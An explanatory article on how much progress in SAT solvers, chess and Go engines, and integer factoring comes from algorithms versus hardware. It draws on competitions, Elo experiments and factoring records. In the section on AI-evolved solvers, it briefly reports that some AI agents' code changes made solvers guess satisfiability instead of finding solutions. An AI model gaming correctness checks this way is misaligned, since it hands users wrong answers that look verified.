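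The best result rises from 73 instances with old solvers on the old machine to 195 with new solvers on the new one, a gain of 122. The new machine adds 20 instances to the old solvers' best result and 89 to the new solvers'. New software adds 33 on the old machine and 102 on the new one. Software's share of the gain therefore depends on which replacement is counted first. It is 102 instances, or 84%, if the machine comes first, and 33, or 27%, if the software does. The average of the two is 67.5 instances, or 55%.

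More than half of the gain required both new software and the new machine. Separately, the two upgrades add 20 and 33 solved instances, and combining them adds another 69.

The software share stays fairly close to 55% under other choices of solvers. The combined results in the last two rows of the table give exactly 50%. Pairing each of the three old solvers with each of the three new ones gives shares from 45% (siege to MapleSat19) to 63% (Grasp to Glucose).

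The new machine helped some solvers much more than others. Grasp solved only 3 more instances on it than on the old one, while siege solved 56 more. MapleSat19 had won the 2019 competition, but on the old machine it solved 29 fewer instances than Glucose. Fichte and his co-authors had no firm explanation, but suspected that MapleSat19's advanced data structures and heavy tuning for modern hardware were responsible.

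They also tested DPLL and CDCL solvers that Donald Knuth had written in the same plain style. Comparing these programs comes closer to separating the effect of clause learning from that of twenty years of refinements. With formulas simplified beforehand, the DPLL program solved 4 instances on the old machine and 45 on the new one, while the CDCL program solved 31 and 104. The old method on the new machine therefore beat the new method on the old machine, which means that clause learning alone helped less than two decades of hardware progress on these instances. The later solvers needed their other improvements to come out ahead.

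### How far to trust the 55%

This figure is a share of additional instances solved, whereas the shares for linear programming were shares of a speedup on a logarithmic scale. All instances solved within the 900-second limit count equally, however long they took, and those that would have needed slightly longer don't count at all. The two kinds of share would agree only if every doubling of speed let a solver finish the same number of additional instances, and the results for Grasp and siege don't show that pattern. New solvers on the new machine also solved nearly all 200 instances, which left little room to measure further progress.

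The choice of instances could have favored either side. Other researchers had sampled the 200 instances from competitions in 2009 and 2012 to cover a range of difficulty, and the set had become popular for tuning solvers. Developers of the newer solvers could have tuned them on these instances, which did not exist when the old solvers appeared. On the other hand, Fichte and his co-authors left out recent competition instances because many were too large for the old machine. New solvers would probably have had their greatest advantage on those instances, and so would the new machine with its larger memory.

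The old machine also needed at least one gigabyte of memory to run a modern operating system and modern solvers, so the researchers chose a Pentium III with 1.5 gigabytes. They note that Intel computers rarely had more than half a gigabyte even around 2002, so a typical machine from 1999 would have been worse for the new solvers. They limited every run to 512 megabytes on both machines, which kept the Xeon from using most of its 128 gigabytes. This could have hidden some of the hardware gain, but raising the limit to one gigabyte for some solvers made very little difference.

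A more serious problem is that nobody checked the solvers' answers. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) call the experiment "bogus" because it counted wrong answers as solved instances. On one formula with no solution, zChaff reported within a tenth of a second that it had found one, and Grasp made the same mistake. Biere and colleagues found nine such discrepancies among the old solvers on new hardware, as well as instances that only zChaff reported as solved. They argue that correcting the results makes the new solvers look much better.

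The correction would turn the 124–124 tie into a lead for new software but would change the order-averaged share less. If the nine discrepancies were all wrong answers, the old solvers' combined total on the new machine would fall to 115, and the software share would rise from 50% to about 54%. The instances that only zChaff claimed could raise it further. The experiment therefore supports a software contribution of about half or somewhat more on these instances, though Fichte and his co-authors warn that other benchmark sets might give a different answer.

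### Yearly rates from the competitions

Grace had tried to measure the speed of progress directly, using published times from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions. She found 189 industrial and handcrafted instances that organizers had used in two consecutive competitions and that some entrant had solved. For each one, she compared the fastest time in the earlier competition with the fastest in the later one.

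On average the later time was 65% of the earlier one, so times fell 19% a year. That is a speedup of about 24% a year, which halves times in a little over three years and is close to the rate that Koch and colleagues later found for integer programming. Times fell 13% a year between the first two contests and 36% a year between the last two. The 2011 contest used a newer processor with a slightly lower clock speed but more memory, and Grace thought this change was too small to explain the difference.

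Performance improved faster on harder instances. It rose by 9% a year on instances that first took under a second, 14% on those that took between one and 100 seconds, and 24% on those that took over 100 seconds. Algorithmic gains in linear programming also grew with problem size, but the pattern here may be partly due to luck. An instance looks hard if every solver happened to do badly on it in the first contest, and later results on it would then probably be better even without real progress.

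Her averaging method probably understates progress. She took the arithmetic mean of the time ratios, which gives great weight to a few instances that became up to ten times slower. The geometric mean that Bixby and Rothberg used would have shown a larger improvement.

Developers may also have tuned their programs for repeated instances. Grace checked for this using random problems, because the organizers draw new instances from the same distributions for every contest, so nobody can prepare for a particular formula. For each type of random problem, she compared solving times across contests. They fell by 12% a year at the 25th percentile, among the easier formulas, and by 29% a year at the 75th.

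Grace's summary puts the improvement in SAT solvers at 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem. That is lower than most of her detailed results. For 2007–2011, the 19% rate is the better figure because it comes directly from the competition times.

She also reproduced examples from João Marques-Silva, one of Grasp's creators, in which progress looks much faster. One formula took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. Another of his tables lists 311 seconds for a 1994 solver and 0.02 seconds for Grasp on the same formula. The times differ between the tables, probably because the solvers or machines did, but both show a speedup of around 16,000 times. At the rate in the competition data, solvers would become about 1.5 times as fast in two years.

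Marques-Silva chose his examples afterwards to illustrate how fast solvers had improved, and they cover the years when clause learning arrived. Later entries in his tables show less improvement. A formula that took Chaff 17 seconds took a 2008 solver 45 seconds, and none of the solvers in the tables solved one of the circuit problems. The examples show how much a new method can gain on formulas that suit it, not how fast SAT solving usually improves.

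### The dispute over two decades of stagnation

In a 2019 talk, Marques-Silva said that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades. Karem Sakallah, who created Grasp with him, repeated the claim at a seminar in 2023.

Biere, Fleury and their co-authors built the SAT Museum partly as a reply. They collected competition winners and other historic solvers, some from their developers' old computers, and fixed faults that had made some of them give wrong answers. They then ran them all on the same type of 2016 machine, with 5,000 seconds per instance. They give the exact counts in slides for a later talk, *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (2023), and the table shows a selection.

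| Solver | 2002 instances (100) | 2011 instances (300) | 2022 instances (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 3 | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | 32 | 103 | 47 |
| SatELite-GTI (2005) | 64 | 156 | 148 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 67 | 193 | 190 |
| Glucose (2012) | 71 | 213 | 201 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 74 | 217 | 237 |
| Kissat (2020) | 80 | 242 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 80 | 249 | 281 |

On the 2022 instances, that year's winner solved six times as many as Chaff, which dates from 2001. Biere and his co-authors find that most years brought little progress, with a jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2005, when SatELite began to simplify formulas before the search. They attribute a later jump, between 2016 and 2020, largely to a combination of techniques, including local search, which starts with a value for every variable and repairs the assignment step by step.

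This pattern makes short comparisons misleading. For *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, researchers ran solvers from 2016 to 2020 on the 2020 instances. The best solvers changed little up to 2018, then improved greatly in 2019 and 2020. Someone who saw only the results up to 2018 could reasonably have concluded that progress had stalled.

Laurent Simon, who had helped to start the modern competitions, suggested that recent instances might have favored recent solvers. The museum's response cited the 2011 instances, which show the same order of progress but a smaller gain. Between 2008 and 2022, the number solved rose by 29% on the 2011 instances and by 48% on the 2022 instances.

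The 2023 competition gives a clearer sign of this selection effect. Its winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, solved 285 of the 2023 instances, 53 more than the 2022 winner. On the 2022 instances it solved 272, nine fewer than the 2022 winner. Entrants submit many of the instances themselves, and Biere and colleagues ask whether several teams had submitted formulas that suited their own techniques.

Results from outside the competitions are mixed. Many applications call a SAT solver repeatedly on slightly different formulas. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested this kind of use in MaxSAT, where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. They found, as Biere and colleagues acknowledge, that competition winners from 2016 to 2020 improved on MiniSat in only two families of problems. But the newer CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin in another task that uses repeated calls, finding the variables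 that have the same value in every solution.

The museum's curators also admit a stake in the outcome, since all of them develop competing solvers or help to run the competition. But the gains appear on instances from many different years, so it would be hard to explain them all by tuning. Whether any step after 2001 counts as a breakthrough depends partly on the definition, because every solver in the table still relies on clause learning.

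### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that AE-Kissat-MAB won the main track with 327 of 400 instances solved, and Kissat-public came second with 321. The 2026 winner solved 276, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) by the research group SAtRes. The difference between these counts doesn't show whether solvers got better or worse, because the organizers change most of the instances every year. For 2026, SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* also lists a new computer cluster and gives a range of 300 to 600 for the number of instances. Measuring progress between years requires running old and new solvers on the same instances, as the museum did.

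The 2026 results show what extra processors can add. The best solver in the main track, which allows only sequential programs, had 5,000 seconds per instance. In the parallel track, a version of SAtRes's solver Mallob used 32 cores and solved 300 instances within 1,000 seconds each. With 25 times as many cores (800), it solved 301 within 200 seconds each, a fifth of the time. These gains depend on software that can divide the search and share learned clauses among cores. The cross-comparison on the Pentium and the Xeon used only sequential solvers, so it did not measure these gains.

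### Solvers that AI improved or wrote

According to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, the developers of AE-Kissat-MAB, the 2025 winner, used language models to optimize an existing solver.

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) went further with a system called SATLUTION. They gave AI agents the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 cycles, one agent planned changes and another edited the code. Automatic checks then rejected versions that crashed or gave wrong answers, and the rest ran on all 400 instances from 2024.

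On the 2025 instances, which the agents had not seen, the three best resulting solvers solved 347, 345 and 344. In the same tests, AE-Kissat-MAB, the official winner, solved 334 and Kissat-public 331, slightly more than in the official competition because the hardware differed. The best solver's lead of 13 over AE-Kissat-MAB is a solid gain by the field's standards. In the museum's tests on the 2022 instances, the best result rose by about seven instances a year between 2008 and 2021, although the two sets differ in difficulty.

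Yu and his colleagues wrote the initial rules, the evaluation program and the main correctness checks themselves. In an early trial of 20 cycles without those rules, seven failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Some of the agents' changes made a solver guess that a formula had a solution instead of finding one.

The process also used roughly 56,000 node-hours of computation, because each of the 70 cycles of tests took about an hour on 800 processor nodes. In a comparison on one machine, the whole improvement would count as software progress, even though abundant computation had helped to produce it.

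Other projects give language models a narrower task. In *AutoSAT*, the models rewrite only the rules that guide the search, such as which variable to try next. The resulting solvers beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems but beat Kissat, a much stronger program, on only 4.

Language models have also written related solvers from scratch. In *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026), an AI agent wrote a complete solver for SMT, an extension of SAT that also covers equations, arithmetic or other structures. The solver contained no human-written code and was competitive on standard problems. In *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026), language models worked from research papers instead of an existing program.

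*Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) describes a later SMT solver that an AI agent built in about a month and whose settings the researchers then tuned automatically. It solved more linear-arithmetic problems than the winner of its track in the 2026 SMT competition did with default settings. The researchers could not rule out that the language model had seen the code of existing solvers during training, so the result does not show how much of the method the agent worked out for itself.

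## Chess and Go programs: dividing gains in playing strength

A chess program chooses its moves within a time limit, so researchers measure its progress by how well it plays, whereas they can time a SAT solver or an optimization program, which runs until it has an answer. They measure playing strength with Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings corresponds to an expected score. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. The expected score rises to about 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead.

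The formula for the algorithmic share cannot use rating points directly, so researchers usually estimate how many points a faster machine adds to an unchanged program and subtract them from the total gain.

### How many points a faster machine adds

A chess program looks ahead through sequences of moves and replies and evaluates the positions it reaches. Each extra level multiplies the number of positions, and Grace cites an estimate that a program has to run six times faster to search one level deeper in the same time. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the chess machine Belle, played versions of it against each other that searched to different depths. An extra level added around 200 rating points for versions rated between 1,400 and 2,000, but less for stronger ones. A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling of speed added about 77 points in that range.

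Grace found that the best programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades. If hardware doubled in speed every two years and each doubling added 77 points, faster machines would account for 77% of the gain. Using a rule of thumb from chess forums, 60 points per doubling of processor speed, lowers this to 60%. Comparisons of the chess program Rybka suggested that doubling the number of processors added 30 to 60 points, and at 30 points the hardware share would be 30%. Grace concluded that hardware might account for about half of the progress, but she described the estimates as very noisy.

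It is hard to improve on Thompson's estimates with historical records, because those records also include gains from software. The computer chess writers David Levy and Monroe Newborn noticed that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about 200 points for each extra level that faster hardware let them search. They took this as support for Thompson's figure. But attributing the whole gain to hardware would mean that software had contributed roughly nothing in eleven years, which Grace found implausible. Most of these programs were also rated above 2,000, where Thompson had found smaller gains.

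Grace reached a similar estimate for Go, where programs improved by about one stone a year over the three decades before neural networks became dominant. A stone is an extra piece that the weaker player gets at the start as a handicap. In tests of several programs, doubling the computation added around 100 Elo points, though later doublings added less. Much of the historical data came from an online server where programs could run on any hardware, and their owners tended to use more powerful machines for important competitions. In the tests, MoGo, a top program in 2008, needed only 64 simulated games per move to match a much weaker program that used 1,024, which suggests how much software mattered.

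### New machines and a new program in 2008

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against each other on standard machines. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the association's top ratings from 1984 to 2018. Progress was very regular except in 2008, when the top rating rose by about as much as it normally did in four years.

That year the association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to one with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average program on the list gained 120 points. At the same time, a new version of Rybka, Deep Rybka 3, replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top of the list. Someone who knew only about the new machines could have credited them with the whole jump, while subtracting a normal year of hardware progress, perhaps 30 points, would have meant crediting almost all of it to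 Rybka.

Two other rating lists, which did not change their hardware in 2008, also show a large jump when Rybka 3 appeared. According to Grace, the jump on the Swedish list was roughly 120 points larger, the amount that the average program had gained. So the new machines and the new program both contributed to the Swedish jump.

The usual conversions do not predict the 120 points well, even though the hardware change is known in detail. The forum rule gives 60 points for the doubled speed and 40 for each of the two doublings in the number of cores, or 140 in total, and the 64-bit system should have added about 30 more. The Rybka comparisons give 90 to 150 points for the cores and the operating system alone, which leaves at most 30 for the doubled speed.

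Another problem with the lists is that differences between ratings published in different years can reflect changes in the scale as well as changes in the programs. At the start of 2012, all the top engines on one of the fixed-hardware lists lost about 200 points at once. The programs could not have become worse, so the organizers had presumably changed their method.

It is safer to compare programs within one edition of a list, on equivalent hardware. Grace did this with ratings from 2013, in which Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was about 200 points weaker than Rybka 4.1 and 256 points weaker than Komodo, the highest-rated engine using the same number of processors. A software gain of 256 points in seven years averages 37 points a year, about three-quarters of the usual 50. But nearly all of it came in a single jump in 2008, so it is weak evidence of the usual rate.

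### Modern engines with the computing power of the 1990s

Even comparisons on equal hardware usually use a fairly recent machine, so they don't rule out that the old engine is the better program on the much slower computers of its own time.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how well Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine from 2016, would play on slower computers. He limited how many positions the engine could search and had it play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older engines. He then used published benchmarks to work out which year's computers could have searched that many positions. Stockfish 8 reached the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion in 1997, at the speed of a 486 processor from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue used 480 specialized chess chips to beat Kasparov.

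He repeated the analysis in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using measurements of how fast old processors ran Stockfish itself instead of a general measure of their speed. This moved the date at which Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. Engines running on PCs of their own time reached that level only around 2006. A 2006 engine on a 2006 computer was therefore about as strong as a 2016 engine on a 1997 computer, so at this level of play, ten years of better software made up for about nine years of slower hardware.

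So the modern engine was also much better with 1990s computing power, which ordinary rating lists could not have shown. Hippke found a smaller gap for the even slower 386 computers of the late 1980s, and argued that no algorithm can do much with so little computation.

Hippke repeatedly halved the engine's thinking time and measured how many points it lost. The engine lost 14 points when the search fell from 17.5 million positions per move to 8.7 million, and 335 points when the search fell from 8,500 to 4,300. Subtracting a fixed 60 or 70 points per doubling therefore overstates hardware's contribution when engines search millions of positions per move and understates it when they search thousands.

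An estimate by Stockfish's developers supports Hippke's dating. They thought that Stockfish 11, on a modern four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of his thinking time. Hippke takes 7.8 million positions per second as typical of such a processor. A thousandth of that is 7,800, slightly more than the 6,200 he lists for a 1995 Pentium.

Memory was an obvious weakness of the experiment. In the comments on *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke acknowledged that he had given Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which a 486 could have used but almost never had. He later found that memory size changed Stockfish's rating by only a few points. Other problems probably made the modern engine look weaker than it was. Hippke ran Stockfish 8 without tuning it for old processors, which may have slowed it by a factor of a few. He also measured the effect of less thinking time by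 having the engine play itself, and such tests tend to exaggerate rating differences.

### How much is adaptation to bigger computers?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano wanted a more exact answer. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for an experiment with two matches:

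- The old engine runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter finds how little computation the new engine needs to beat it.
- The new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much computation the old engine needs to beat it.

The first match measures how much better the new software is at the task the old developers were working on. The second also measures adaptation. If the new engine needs only a hundredth of the old hardware in the first match, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware in the second, much of the apparent software progress is adaptation.

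Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried the second match with Rebel 6, whose developer had been among the strongest competitors of the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which proves that it is stronger but not by how much. Hippke estimated from the engines' existing ratings that about one game in 2,200 would be a draw, so even a rough measurement would have taken weeks on an ordinary computer.

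He then compared two versions of Stockfish that were closer in strength, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13. Over the same period, good consumer processors became about 8 times faster at running the program. Software therefore contributed five of the eight doublings, or 63%, and hardware contributed the other three.

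Hippke himself calculated the split in rating points and got a lower figure. Eight times as much computation added 189 points to Stockfish 3. The two versions were 379 points apart on a rating list that includes many engines, and 631 points apart in Stockfish's own tests, where versions play only each other. He divided 189 by each gap and concluded that hardware explained 30–50% of the progress and algorithms 50–70%.

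But both gaps come from tests on equal hardware, so they measure only the software gain. Adding the hardware gain gives totals of roughly 568 and 820 points, which makes software's share 67% or 77%. Hippke divided the hardware gain by the software gain and treated the result as a share of the total, a mistake readers could also make with Grace's headline figure.

All of these games were 30 seconds or less, and longer games might give a different result. The factor of 32 also includes any adaptation to modern hardware. To remove that effect, someone would have to slow Stockfish 13 down until it was only as strong as Stockfish 3 on a 2013 computer.

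One commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that modern engines use very large tables in memory for positions they have already examined, while older engines were written for machines with little memory, so he expected adaptation to be a large part of the gain. Another thought chess was a poor guide to AI in general, because people had chosen it for its long record of slow, consistent progress. Christiano replied that machine learning had also advanced through an accumulation of little tricks.

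### What a regression on computing power can and cannot separate

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power each had used, and reached a conclusion far more favorable to hardware. (This is Neil Thompson, Sherry's co-author, not Ken Thompson of Belle.) A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, or 73 per doubling. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, and they attributed the remaining 12% to other factors, such as algorithmic improvements that did not depend on computing power. For Go programs since 1990, a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 246 points, but computing power explained only 49% of the variation.

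The 88% is not a hardware share in the sense used for solvers, because it can include gains from software. Suppose that faster machines add exactly 25 points a year and better software adds another 25. A graph of ratings against computing power will be a straight line, and the regression will attribute all 50 points to computing power, although half came from software. The regression can detect a separate contribution from software only to the extent that software and computing power improved at different times.

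The measure of computing power adds to the problem because, for chess, Thompson and his co-authors used positions examined per second, which depends on the code as well as the machine. If a programmer makes the code twice as fast, the program will appear to have twice the computing power, even on the same computer. Extra spending also raises the figures. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second largely because IBM had built a very expensive machine, so its strength reflects IBM's budget as well as general progress in hardware.

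In an appendix, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* applies a standard check, comparing changes from one observation to the next instead of overall levels to remove the shared upward trend. For chess, the estimated gain from ten times the computing power fell from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55, and computing power explained only 3% of the variation. The Go result was more robust, with a gain of 209 points and 24% of the variation explained. The paper notes that this is a demanding test, since programmers may need time to take advantage of new hardware.

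The share of the chess gains attributed to computing power depends heavily on which of these estimates is used. In the chess data, computing power grew by 38% a year, or about tenfold every seven years, while ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, it accounts for about 90% of the annual gain. The share falls to about 75% at 200 points, the figure Deep Blue's designers had expected, and to 35% at 93 points.

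Thompson and his co-authors defend a causal interpretation by citing experiments in each field and the large sums people have spent on computing power. These are good reasons to believe that more computing power makes programs stronger, and Hippke's tests confirm it. But this evidence doesn't show that more computing power would have produced the same gains with the software of 1957. Thompson and his co-authors are more careful in their conclusion than in their 88% figure, since they credit the progress to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

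### Neural evaluation and the cost of training

Until August 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with rules that chess experts had written by hand and that its developers had tuned through large numbers of test games. The developers then added a small neural network that could do the same job. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes its training on millions of positions that a chess program had already searched and scored. A typical move affects only part of the network's calculation, so the engine can update the previous result instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

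With equal thinking time, the new version was about 90 points stronger than the old one. It searched only about half as many positions per second, Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. By the measure Thompson and his co-authors used for chess, its computing power had roughly halved on the same machine. Stockfish 12, the first official release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11, Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

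The training data then grew quickly. Stockfish 13 used a network retrained on billions of positions. For Stockfish 14, in 2021, the developers combined billions of evaluations from Stockfish with billions more from Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a much larger neural network. They put the gain since 2016 at about 80 points a year, well above Grace's 50. However, tests between versions of one engine tend to inflate such figures.

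The newest version of Stockfish, from September 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than its predecessor, and Stockfish remains the leading engine in championships. According to the announcement, *Stockfish 19* (2026), the developers trained the engine's network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. Training a network can take as little as a couple of hours on a graphics processor, so much of the computation probably goes into scoring the positions.

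Comparing playing strength with equal thinking time leaves out the computing used to develop the programs. If someone runs Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 19 on the same computer, the whole difference counts as software progress, as did the whole gain when AI agents used thousands of hours of computing to improve a SAT solver. Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 has the same problem, because the newer version used a neural network. His earlier experiment avoids it, since Stockfish 8 still relied on handwritten rules.

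The effect may be even larger in Go. One commenter on Christiano's post wrote that KataGo, a modern Go engine, reaches a strong amateur level on a single processor core with one simulated game per move, which older engines could not do even on large computing clusters. He attributed most of the improvement to hardware that made training neural networks practical, since the search methods were fairly old.

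Chess engines have long used computation done in advance, such as endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. These tables add little to an engine's strength. *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish documentation, reports tests in which they added about 15 points to versions 6 to 8 and fewer than 3 to version 15, whose network already played endgames well. The tests of handwritten rules also took a great deal of computing time, much of it donated by volunteers.

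Christiano had asked experimenters to leave out any tables or learned rules that took more computation to produce than the old engine's developers had available. To do this with Stockfish 19, experimenters would have to retrain its network on computers from an earlier decade, using far fewer positions, and measure how much of its strength remained.

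## Integer factoring: larger records, more computing and better sieves

Unlike chess programs, people who set factoring records have no time limit and can use as many machines as they can get. Factoring a whole number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. A computer can multiply two 125-digit primes almost instantly, but factoring one 250-digit number in 2020 took about 2,700 years of processor-core time, spread over many machines.

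The RSA encryption system, published in 1977, relies on this difference. Each public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. In late 2019, 90% of the certificates that secure web connections used RSA signatures, according to *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020). Most factoring records are for published challenge numbers. Some are named for their length in decimal digits, such as RSA-129, and others for their length in bits, such as RSA-768, which has 232 digits.

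### From relations to factors

The fastest methods look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number to be factored. To factor 1,649, take the whole numbers just above its square root, square them and subtract 1,649:

- 41² leaves 32, which is 2⁵.
- 42² leaves 115, which is 5 × 23.
- 43² leaves 200, which is 2³ × 5².

Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Multiplying 41 by 43 gives 1,763, which leaves 114 after subtracting 1,649. So 114² and 80² must differ by a multiple of 1,649, and in fact 114² − 80² = 34 × 194 = 4 × 1,649. The two prime factors of 1,649 are 17, which also divides 34, and 97, which also divides 194.

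The first and third lines are called relations, because their remainders split entirely into small primes. The second is no use here, because no other line has a factor of 23 to pair with it and make a square. To factor a large number, a program needs a vast number of relations, which it finds by sieving. Multiples of a prime occur at regular intervals, so the program can mark them without dividing every candidate. A second stage, the matrix step, searches for a combination of relations in which every prime appears an even number of times. For the 240-digit RSA-240, Boudot and colleagues collected 8.9 billion relations and reduced them to a matrix with 282 million rows.

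In the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance developed in the early 1980s, the remainders have about half as many digits as the original number. The number field sieve, which grew out of an idea John Pollard had in 1988, replaces each remainder with two much smaller numbers that must both split into small primes. For large inputs, both numbers split more often than a single quadratic sieve remainder does, but the method involves more complicated mathematics and a larger matrix.

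### How the gain grows with size

Mathematicians write the expected running times of both sieves with one formula, where n is the number to be factored and ln is the natural logarithm:

L[u, v] = exp(v × (ln n)^u × (ln ln n)^(1 − u))

The quadratic sieve takes about L[1/2, 1] steps and the number field sieve about L[1/3, 1.923], where 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. The first number in the brackets matters most for very large inputs, and a smaller value means slower growth. Strictly, the second number also includes an unknown term, written o(1), that shrinks towards zero as n grows. Setting it to zero gives these estimates:

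| Digits | Quadratic sieve, steps | Number field sieve, steps | Speedup from changing sieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.34 (about 3 times slower) |
| 130 | 8.7 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 |
| 155 | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 4 |
| 250 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²³ | 270 |

The gain from the new sieve depends so strongly on the size of the number that switching to it slows factoring at one size and greatly speeds it up at another. If machines also became 1,000 times faster, the new sieve would account for 17% of the combined speedup at 155 digits and 45% at 250.

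The calculation is crude, mainly because of the unknown term. Boudot and colleagues warn that this term can easily absorb any speedup that grows only as a power of the number of digits. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), Lenstra and Verheul compared the formula with the factorization of RSA-155, a 155-digit number. The formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, but the real computation used fewer than 3 × 10¹⁷, so the estimate was nearly 70 times too high. They consider the formula usable for scaling a measured time to a slightly larger number, but not for predicting a time from scratch. The calculation also leaves out memory use and all later improvements to either sieve.

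### What the records measure

Grace found that the largest factored number had grown from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, or about 5.5 digits a year. (The record when she wrote, RSA-768 from December 2009, has 232 digits.) The processor time used to set a record had grown about ten-thousandfold since 1990. That figure is approximate because the older entries are measured in years on a machine running a million instructions per second, and the newer ones in years on a 1 GHz processor.

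Grace could not divide the progress between hardware and algorithms. Nobody had limited how much computing the record-setters could use, so larger records reflected a mix of faster processors, more processors, longer runs and better methods. One way to separate these would be to measure how large a number people could factor in a fixed time. Another would be to compare the computing used to factor a larger number with the amount its size should have required, but she found no reasonable estimate of that amount.

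The quadratic sieve formula gives a very rough estimate of how much of the progress came from better methods. *General Purpose Factoring Records*, the table behind Grace's figures, lists a 116-digit number that took 275 of the older machine-years to factor with that sieve in 1990. According to *Integer factorization records*, RSA-768 took almost 2,000 years on a 2.2 GHz core, which is around 16,000 times as much computation as the 1990 factorization, using her conversion. The formula implies that the quadratic sieve would have needed about 240 million times as much. Better methods therefore reduced the computation by a factor of about 15,000, which is half of the total progress on a logarithmic scale. If the 240 million is wrong by a factor of ten, the share could be as low as 43% or as high as 55%. The other half came from extra computation, which includes buying or borrowing more machines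 as well as using faster ones, so hardware progress alone contributed less than half.

Digits per year is a poor measure even of total progress, because the difficulty added by each extra digit varies. By the number field sieve formula, factoring a 110-digit number takes five times as much computation as factoring a 100-digit number, while a 260-digit number takes 2.6 times as much as a 250-digit one. The record also depends on whether anyone tries to break it. It rose by only eight digits between December 2009 and November 2019, then by ten in the next three months.

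### Two sieves on one workstation

The 129-digit and 130-digit records offer a much cleaner comparison. About 600 volunteers factored RSA-129 with the quadratic sieve, finishing in April 1994, and another team factored RSA-130 with the number field sieve in April 1996. Lenstra's announcement, *Factorization of RSA-130* (1996), reported that RSA-130 had taken only a fraction of the computer time used for RSA-129.

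*A World Wide Number Field Sieve Factoring Record*, by Cowie, Dodson and colleagues, compares the sieving times for RSA-129 and RSA-130. Volunteers had contributed time on many kinds of machine, so the paper estimates how long each job would have taken on one Sparc 10 workstation. RSA-129 would have taken about 120 years with the quadratic sieve, and RSA-130 16.5 years with the number field sieve and 24 megabytes of memory. The number field sieve was thus about 7 times faster on a slightly harder problem. One more digit adds roughly 20% to the quadratic sieve's work at this size, so the number field sieve would have been nearly 9 times faster on the same number.

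With its unknown term set to zero, the formula predicts a gain of only 1.3 at 130 digits. Cowie and colleagues started from the measured times and used the formula only to scale them up. They concluded that the number field sieve would need less than a twentieth of the quadratic sieve's time for a 512-bit (155-digit) number, whereas the formula alone gives a quarter. The gain at 250 digits may therefore be well above 270, but no quadratic sieve record is close enough to that size to check this.

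A ninefold gain in two years would mean a halving time of less than eight months. However, the number field sieve dated from 1988, and earlier experiments had suggested that it overtook the quadratic sieve well below 130 digits. The gain appeared in the records when a team first used the method at that scale, after years of work to make it practical. Cutting planes in integer programming also produced a measured jump long after they were first proposed.

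The advantage also depended on memory. With 12 megabytes instead of 24, the RSA-130 sieving would have taken 32 years on the same workstation, nearly twice as long. And the comparison covers only sieving. The RSA-130 matrix had about seven times as many rows and columns as the RSA-129 matrix, and the number field sieve was still at a disadvantage on that step. Thousands of computers can share the sieving with little communication, but the matrix step needs machines with a lot of memory and fast connections between them.

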